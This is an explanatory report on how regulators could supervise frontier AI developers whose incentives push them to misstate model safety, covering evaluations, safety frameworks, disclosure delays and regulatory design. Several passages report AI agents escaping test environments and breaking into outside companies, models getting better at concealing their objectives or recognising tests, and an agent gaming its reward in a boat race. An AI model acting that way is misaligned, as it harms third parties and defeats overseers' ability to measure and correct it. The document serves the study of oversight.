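# Supervising frontier AI developers that have reasons to misstate how safe their systems are

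## What supervising a frontier AI developer involves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. The legal article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. Governments worry about this range of abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines frontier models as those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and adds that such capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

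Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand information and choose what to examine and how to respond. Officials have supervised banks and nuclear plants this way for decades. The supervisor of an AI developer depends largely on what the developer reports about its own models, and the developer can gain by not telling the whole truth.

### What developers produce on safety

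A supervisor starts by reading the developer's safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, since rewritten, the company would add new security protections before releasing any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

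The developer runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached such a point. These are tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. For example, testers might give a model a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in. The results can determine whether the developer releases the model. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

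A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A reader might learn from it how often the model refused requests for help with a nerve agent, and what the developer changed after the model failed to refuse.

A safety case goes further because it must reach a conclusion. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A simple one might argue that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen because it failed a set of laboratory-planning tests, that the tests were fair because experts passed them, and that outsiders cannot retrain the model to do better because the company keeps it secure. A critic can challenge any of these steps. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage suggests placing the case for each system inside a larger one for the whole organisation, which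 would also cover outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

There are also incident reports, which describe what went wrong in practice. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer with little human direction) had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that developers have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later.

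The developer writes all of these documents, usually runs the tests behind them, and has wide freedom in choosing those tests. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that no universal standards exist for testing the safety of AI systems (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026).

### Why the regulator knows less than the firm

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows things that the other needs to know and cannot easily find out. An AI developer holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so nobody else can run the model without its safeguards unless the company agrees. It also holds the logs of what the model did in tests and in daily work, and it employs the people who ran the tests and remember which results surprised them.

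Developers also have most of the expertise. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, points to stark differences in technical knowledge and pay between the industry and its potential regulators. The knowledge gap is widest for internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, often before any public release. An outsider may not even know that the model exists. Wills argues that supervisors with a right to request information could learn of advances that a developer has noticed but not yet announced. They would still face far more material than they could read, and would have to rely on the company's summaries for much of it.

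The developer's own knowledge is also limited. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models write a large share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Anthropic added that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". It also told investors that it may discover some capabilities only after deploying a model (The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

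A supervisor has to ask whether the company is reporting what it knows about the safety of its systems, and whether it knows enough. Access to records and penalties for lying help make its reporting honest, but they do little when the company itself doesn't know enough, which requires better tests.

### Rules, supervision and enforcement

Supervision comes between rule-making and enforcement. A legislature makes rules in advance for all firms, for example by requiring developers to test before release whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons. Enforcement follows a suspected breach, when officials investigate, bring a case and seek a penalty. A supervisor would act before anyone had broken a rule, by reading the developer's test plan, asking staff why they stopped testing after two days, and perhaps pressing for another week.

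Wills takes the model from banking, where supervisors can review internal documents, interview employees at every level, examine new products before they reach the market and require changes. For AI, he proposes that the law forbid companies from training models above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. The supervisor could start with informal guidance and, if serious risks appeared, delay a launch or in an extreme case revoke a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue on separate grounds that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. This approach suits supervision because much of what a supervisor needs to see, such as internal deployment and the handling of test results, concerns the company as a whole rather than any one product.

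Wills concedes that supervisors with discretion can act arbitrarily, leave firms unsure how to comply, or defer too much to an industry that pays far better than the state. Hackers may also target them for the secrets they hold. In his longer article, he would therefore limit supervision to fields where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risks of discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI qualifies, mainly because the technology changes so quickly that fixed rules go out of date. Someone who believes a few durable rules would be enough has good reason to disagree.

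Several public bodies already do parts of this work, with very different powers:

- California's attorney general, the state's chief law officer, enforces its consumer-protection law and sued OpenAI in November 2026.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models and studies their risks.
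- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal consumer-protection and competition agency, acts against deceptive claims by businesses.

### Reasons to misstate safety

A developer that spends another month testing gives its rivals a month to gain on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down on its own. Suspicion among developers makes the race worse. Brundage observes that a company that doubts its competitors' safety claims may start to cut corners itself, and he believes this is already happening.

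The money at stake is large. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, and that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity. Anthropic must make many of those payments however much capacity it uses, so a delayed launch reduces its income but not what it owes. A stock-market listing adds shareholders who watch each quarter's figures. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to that kind of doubt on the day the shares began trading in November. He promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either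 business or political pressure", according to the Hindustan Times in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a supervisor cannot check the promise until Anthropic has a bad quarter and a bad test result at the same time.

Safety frameworks can give developers a reason to understate how dangerous their models are. Once an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company has to pay for more security, restrict what users can do, or hold the model back. A developer that can place its model just under the threshold avoids these measures. Customers notice the restrictions. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its model Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop users' tasks, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic,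 whose customers had complained of refusals, said that its updated models would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions. Fewer false alarms are an improvement, but the percentage alone does not show whether the company removed false alarms or true ones.

Liability can discourage a company from writing down what it finds, or from looking. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The charge, which no court has yet decided, is much stronger because it alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published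 detailed technical and independent reports. Silence also carries legal risk, because the state accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety as well.

Concern for reputation gives developers mixed incentives. CNA reported that Anthropic told investors its public positions on safety could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". But some observers think the companies benefit from alarm. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that calls for caution help the largest developers look like the safest bet and shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI noted that it had paused training of its most advanced models. Both views can be right, because a company may gain from warning about AI in general and still lose by admitting that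 one of its models failed a particular test, which is the information a supervisor needs.

### Reasons to be honest

A developer and its supervisor deal with each other repeatedly. Wills notes that companies that volunteer information can expect lighter oversight. But an official who has caught one false statement will ask for the raw records behind the developer's later claims.

Business partners can also demand evidence. Brundage lists corporate purchasing requirements, investors' checks before large loans, and insurers' criteria, with lower premiums for companies that meet a higher standard. Insurance seems least useful for the most severe risks, because insurers can't offer lower premiums for losses they won't cover. Anthropic's prospectus, as Nolan quotes it, includes a warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity" to cover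 a catastrophic AI incident.

Listing on a stock exchange puts pressure on a developer, but it also creates a legal duty to disclose risks to investors. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page disclosure document to these risks, Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But length is a poor measure of candour. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot".

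Employees are harder to manage than investors, because they see the test results and can leave. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 with a public post calling for a pause in development, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns, the Associated Press reported. Both men objected to the direction of the technology rather than exposing a false report, but their departures make it harder for a company to count on its employees' silence. Brundage infers that the better the law protects whistleblowers, the more employees' silence suggests that nothing flagrant is wrong.

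Finally, developers fear an accident. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News. This gives each developer a strong interest in its rivals' honesty. It gives the developer less reason to be honest itself, because a rival's accident would hurt it even if it had been truthful.

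A developer that admits a bad safety result loses money immediately and with certainty, whereas one that misstates it loses money later, and mostly only if somebody finds out or the model does harm. The honesty a supervisor can expect therefore depends heavily on the chance of detection.

### Misleading without lying

A company can give a false picture of its models even if all its employees are honest. Suppose a team tests a model for skill at cyberattacks a week before launch. If the model fails, as everyone hoped, the team writes up the result. If it succeeds, the team checks whether the task was too easy, whether a software fault leaked the answer, and whether a second run gives a similar score. Each check is sensible, but because the team runs them only on unwelcome results, it corrects errors that make the model look dangerous and misses those that make it look safe.

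A developer acting in good faith can still misstate how safe its systems are. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Any developer would have to admit the same. Because a penalty for lying will not deter people who believe what they write, the supervisor has to look at how the team worked, including what it agreed beforehand to count as a bad result and whether it searched for mistakes in the good results as hard as in the bad ones.

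## List the ways a safety claim can mislead

A misrepresentation is a false statement, a material omission or a selective presentation that makes a developer or its system look safer than the developer's own evidence shows. A supervisor can check a developer's documents for seven patterns that have this effect. Several can arise without dishonesty. Critics of the developers supplied most of the examples below, and the developers dispute some of them.

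### Seven patterns to check for

1. A false statement. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, a rating that triggers safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. It wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating them. On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the findings of a watchdog called the Midas Project. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant some of the safeguards only for models that can also act alone over long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability, so its defence rests on something nobody can yet measure well.

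2. An omitted result. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control (a model escaping human direction). The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It did publish evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that these do not cover loss of control. A supervisor would need to find out whether OpenAI worked out the tiers and left them out, or never worked them out.

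3. A test with weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it the right tools. Meta concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous cyber skills. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The model turned out not to be dangerous, so Meta was right, but its tests could not have told it so. AI Lab Watch calls its own examples cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison.

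4. The best of several runs. A developer could run a refusal test five times and publish only the run in which the model refused most often. Readers would see one number and have no reason to suspect the other four. Google DeepMind's rescoring of a test of AI research skill, which was not a case of hiding runs, gives an idea of how much the choice can matter. The model scored about 0.15 with one attempt at each task and about 0.72 with several, AI Lab Watch reports. For a dangerous skill the higher figure is the more cautious one, since a real attacker can also try again.

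5. A test on a different model version. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the update safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later, with separate documentation. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Exact version numbers in the test records would settle the matter.

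6. A threshold redefined after a model approached it. xAI wrote in its framework of August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a coding model that acts on its own may carry more risk of loss of control. The exemption might be defensible, but xAI would have been more convincing if it had written it down before it needed it.

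7. A late disclosure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, recount. By their account nobody had detected the intrusions when they happened. A company can be late because it hid something or because it wasn't looking, and the supervisor needs to know which.

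### How far developers keep their promises

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

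A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. The 53% is best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm.

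A company can also keep its promises easily if it has promised very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on whether it stated the level of risk it would accept in a way that an outsider could verify. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, which will make it hard for a supervisor to show that a company broke its promise.

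Aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young industry. But a company that combined the best practices from the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company with a thin framework may still behave carefully.

Developers also seem to be publishing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. The fall is partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as xAI (which scored 14) and collected the information themselves for six companies. The rewritten indicators also make it harder to interpret changes in a single company's score,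 such as OpenAI's drop of 14 points or Meta's of 29. Cases where a company stopped publishing a particular fact are firmer evidence. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Safety information is the most likely to be missing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards, which are similar to system cards. More than 90% of them include the technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half. These figures show only whether a subject appears, and a developer can fill a section on safety without giving a usable result.

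The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent scorecard. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, so the grades are averaged opinions. A few indicators also reward cooperation or agreement, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit, a finding that matters more to a supervisor than the grades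 do.

### Breaking a promise, changing it and misreporting it

A company breaks a commitment when it acts against a policy still in force. It changes the commitment when it replaces the policy, and it misreports when it gives a false account of what it did or found. A supervisor who treats all three as equally bad will encourage companies to make no commitments.

If the Midas Project is right about the missing risk tiers, OpenAI broke a commitment, because it had not withdrawn the framework containing that commitment. OpenAI would have misreported if it had falsely claimed to have assigned the tiers.

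Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, implied that the company would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic openly dropped that pledge in version 3.0, published in February 2026, and promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that, if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

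Holden Karnofsky advocated the change in part because, he said, the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Dropping the promise removes the temptation to understate what a model can do, but it also removes whatever protection the promise gave.

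In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, and so made future agreements between developers and governments harder. He also thanks the company for saying in advance that it would not keep the promises. Both judgements seem fair, because anyone who had counted on a pause lost something but learned of it before a dangerous model arrived.

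Other companies gave less explanation for their changes. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling in the speed of AI research, from one of its danger thresholds, and replaced the names of its review bodies with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they accept that some may reflect lessons learned or may not have affected internal practice. They suggest that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, which a supervisor could easily require.

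Misreporting is hard to spot because each sentence may be true. Anthropic once described a biology test as saturated, meaning that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored too high for the test to rule out danger. According to AI Lab Watch, when Anthropic released Claude 4, it said that its models were below the test's threshold and did not mention its earlier verdict. Someone who read only the later report would have found the result reassuring. AI Lab Watch allows that some such reporting choices may be justified.

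It can also be unclear which policy a company has to follow. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. The pause that Anthropic gave up in February was therefore never part of the compliance framework. OpenAI also keeps two frameworks, and says the newer one explains how its existing practices fit legal requirements. A company with two policies can point to whichever one it has followed, so the supervisor should ask before each release which one governs it.

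### When the 2026 intrusions came to light

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the Associated Press, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and Freedman and Hadfield.

| Incident | Date of the event | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who brought it to light |
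|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | No date given; Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | Between July 21 and July 30, during a review of its records | No date given | July 30 | Anthropic |

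Freedman and Hadfield, who want the government to license outside bodies to check developers, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a strong point about Anthropic, which could probably have kept quiet. It is weaker for OpenAI. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI's announcement only told the public who was responsible.

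Anthropic took about three months to disclose and OpenAI just over a week, but the difference is weak evidence of how honest they are. Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's announcement and published what it found within nine days, so almost all of its delay came from not knowing about the event. A supervisor should count the delay from the day a company learned of the event to judge its candour, and from the day of the event to judge its monitoring.

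The missing dates in the fourth column matter too, because an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot change its passwords or look for stolen data. A supervisor should therefore ask when the developer told the victims before asking when it told the press.

### What the public record leaves out

All of this evidence covers only what somebody noticed and published. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. If a developer ran a test, disliked the result and deleted it, its system card would look the same as if nobody had run the test. A scorecard built on public documents and companies' survey answers could not reveal the difference. A lack of proven cases is therefore poor evidence that misreporting is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

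The record can also make a candid company look worse than a secretive one. Suppose two developers each have three intrusions in a year. One searches its logs, finds all three and publishes them, while the other never searches. A supervisor who ranked them by known incidents would send inspectors to the wrong company. Critics' findings have the same bias, since Gallagher could cite page 29 against OpenAI only because OpenAI had published it.

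Voluntary disclosure is some evidence of candour, and it is stronger evidence when the company had less to lose by staying silent. A developer whose victim has already gone public gains little by waiting. Anthropic had more to lose by disclosing when it reported intrusions that nobody outside the company had connected to it, so its disclosure counts for more. Even then, a supervisor comparing developers has to find out how hard each one looked for incidents.

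## Choose between rules, performance monitoring and trust

A regulator that cannot tell from public documents which developers are candid must still decide what to require of each one and how far to trust it. In rule-based supervision, the regulator prescribes specific actions and checks that the developer took them. In performance-monitored supervision, the regulator sets a safety result and measures whether the developer achieves it, but lets the developer choose how. In trust-based supervision, the regulator relies mainly on the developer's own reports and promises, and checks them rarely or only when it suspects a problem.

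### One requirement under each mode

Suppose a legislature decides that no frontier model may give substantial help in making a biological weapon. The table gives a hypothetical example of how a regulator might put this into practice.

| | Rules | Performance monitoring | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator writes | Before release, test the model on these 200 questions about pathogens and block answers on these topics | Novices using the model must do no more than 5 percentage points better at planning laboratory work than novices using a search engine | Keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low, and report how you do it |
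| What the firm files | A dated record of the test, the score and the blocked topics | The model, in the form that customers will use | A safety case signed by an executive |
| What officials check | Whether the firm ran the test and blocked the topics | The results of a trial that they run themselves | Whether the report arrived and seems plausible |
| How a dishonest firm gets round it | It trains the model to refuse the 200 questions and little else | It submits a more heavily guarded version than it sells | It leaves out the worst result |

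The choice between rules, performance monitoring and trust affects what kind of cheating the regulator should look for. Under a testing rule, a dishonest firm may not need to lie, because it can run the test, have the model refuse the questions, and file a report in which every line is true. To get around performance monitoring, the firm has to build a second version of its product, which takes several engineers and leaves traces in the code. Under trust, one person can mislead the regulator by deleting a paragraph.

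The modes also differ in who decides what "substantial help" means. Under performance monitoring, the regulator must commit to a number, which critics can attack. The rule avoids defining the term by using a list of questions instead. Under trust, the firm decides, and it has the most to gain from a generous definition.

### Principles, rules and plans

Lawyers have long distinguished between rules and principles. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the example of a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, which is a rule, and a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed", which is a principle. Lawmakers who set a rule decide in advance what safe behaviour is, whereas a principle leaves the driver to decide and an official to judge the result. There are many degrees in between, and Schuett and colleagues choose one for each requirement separately. Their most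 abstract wording for AI testing would oblige companies to test their systems adequately. A more specific version would name evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A full rule would prescribe the test protocol.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it applies. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps, and is close to rule-based supervision. Performance-based regulation applies to the firm's output. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The firm has to study its own hazards and write a plan to control them, and in some versions it also has to follow the plan.

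American meat inspection shows why a regulator might want such plans. Inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them ("poke and sniff"), which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued regulations that required meat and poultry processors to find the points in production where they could stop contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do when a measurement exceeded the limit. The companies choose the limits and need no approval beforehand, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. Massachusetts asks less of companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals. They must write a plan to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but the law doesn't require them to carry it out.

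California's SB 53 is also management-based regulation, with the developer's safety framework as the plan. Because the plan is binding, SB 53 is closer to the meat rules than to the Massachusetts law. How well such a law works depends on whether officials can run the model and read the test logs, much as meat inspectors take samples.

Neither of these classifications includes trust, because trust concerns how closely the regulator checks, whatever the law requires. A speed limit on a road without police is a rule supervised on trust. Principles are easy to confuse with trust because both leave a lot to the firm, but a regulator can still check closely whether firms follow principles. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles for frontier AI, combined with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in the developers'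 offices.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that how much a regulator trusts a firm should depend on how the firm behaves. The regulator should start with persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the regulator should impose increasingly severe sanctions: a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its loss. When the firm reforms, the regulator should move back towards persuasion. Persuasion works because both sides know the firm could eventually lose its licence. The intermediate sanctions matter too, because a regulator that can only close a company down will rarely dare to do it, and the company knows this.

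A supervisor that escalates gradually might first phone an AI developer about a missing test result, then order it to repeat the test with outsiders present. But starting gently makes sense only if society can survive the first failure, so that the supervisor can learn from it and respond. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the supervisor may not get that opportunity. It could therefore be patient about late paperwork but still insist on evidence of safety before a release.

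### How rules go out of date

Schuett and colleagues note that rules are usually easier to verify and cheaper to enforce than principles, and that firms know in advance what the law requires. Rules also leave less room for creative interpretation, which is a further reason to favor them when a supervisor suspects a developer of dishonesty.

Their main weakness is that they go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That September, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the threshold almost certainly would not have covered it. The bill counted only the computing power used in training, but a model's ability had come to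 depend heavily on how much it used to answer a question.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also show how hard it is to say what counts as training. If a developer restarts a crashed training run, does the repeated work count twice? Does the computing power used to generate artificial training data count? Regulators could settle each point, but developers would have an incentive to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold. The threshold in SB 1047 determined which models it covered, but rules about what developers must do can also become outdated. For example, a legal duty to run a particular biology test loses its value once models score too high for the test to rule out danger.

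Rules can also fail to prevent accidents even when everyone follows them. Early American nuclear regulation imposed detailed requirements on power plants. Schuett and colleagues write that these requirements failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, and that many people considered them too burdensome. They add that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, and that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the technology came from the military. AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies, so their first detailed rules are likely to be worse than the early nuclear ones.

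Rules can still work for things that change slowly. Schuett and colleagues think the law can already specify which categories of information developers must report about their models. A duty to keep test logs for five years, or to record the exact model version used in each test, would still apply after many changes in technology.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

A regulator that monitors performance does not need to know how to make a product safe. Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to be generally more cost-effective than prescribing technology wherever the government can measure the result well, because each firm can look for the cheapest way to achieve that result. The Volkswagen case shows how heavily performance monitoring depends on good measurement.

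The United States limits how much nitrogen oxide, a gas that damages the lungs, a car may emit. To get approval, a car had to pass a laboratory test on rollers, in which a driver followed a fixed, published schedule of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The car used its full pollution controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

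Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to argue that the road test was unfair. The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that helped little. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. The cheating had lasted about seven years, including 16 months after the evidence became public.

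Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a firm gaming rules, although in Coglianese and Lazer's terms the emissions limit is a performance standard. Both descriptions fit, because a performance standard needs a test procedure, and the procedure is itself a rule. Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would look like, so it could follow the procedure without achieving the intended result. A test under normal driving conditions revealed the problem, but regulators needed the power to withhold approval to get the truth from the company.

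A supervisor could apply both lessons to the biological requirement. Officials could open ordinary customer accounts under changing names and try new ways of getting dangerous help each month. The law could let them hold back a developer's next model until the developer explained a bad result. AI adds a difficulty that cars don't have, because a model may recognise a test without being programmed to.

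A measure can also go wrong without any dishonesty. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the law and AI research institute LawAI, describes an AI agent that was rewarded for collecting points in a boat race. Its designers expected it to finish the course quickly, but it drove in circles collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats. The paper applies the lesson to regulation, where a developer can meet the wording of a requirement without achieving its purpose. A developer that trained its model only to do badly on an official biology test might produce one that refuses to discuss vaccines, yet still helps an attacker who breaks a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

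### Harms too rare to count

Cars pollute on every trip, so anyone with the right equipment can measure their emissions. A regulator can't measure an AI developer's safety by counting the biological attacks its models have assisted, because there may be none for many years even if the risk is high.

A clean record would prove little. Suppose that five developers operate for ten years without such an attack, which makes 50 company-years. If each company had the same yearly chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of a clean decade would be (1 − *p*)^50. That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so a clean decade could not rule out a yearly risk that high at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a yearly risk of one in a thousand, the five companies would need about 600 years without an attack. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays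 the same while the models become more capable.

The regulator therefore has to measure something it can observe more often, such as how many hours skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards. Somebody then has to show that this number tracks the real risk, but there are no past attacks to compare it with.

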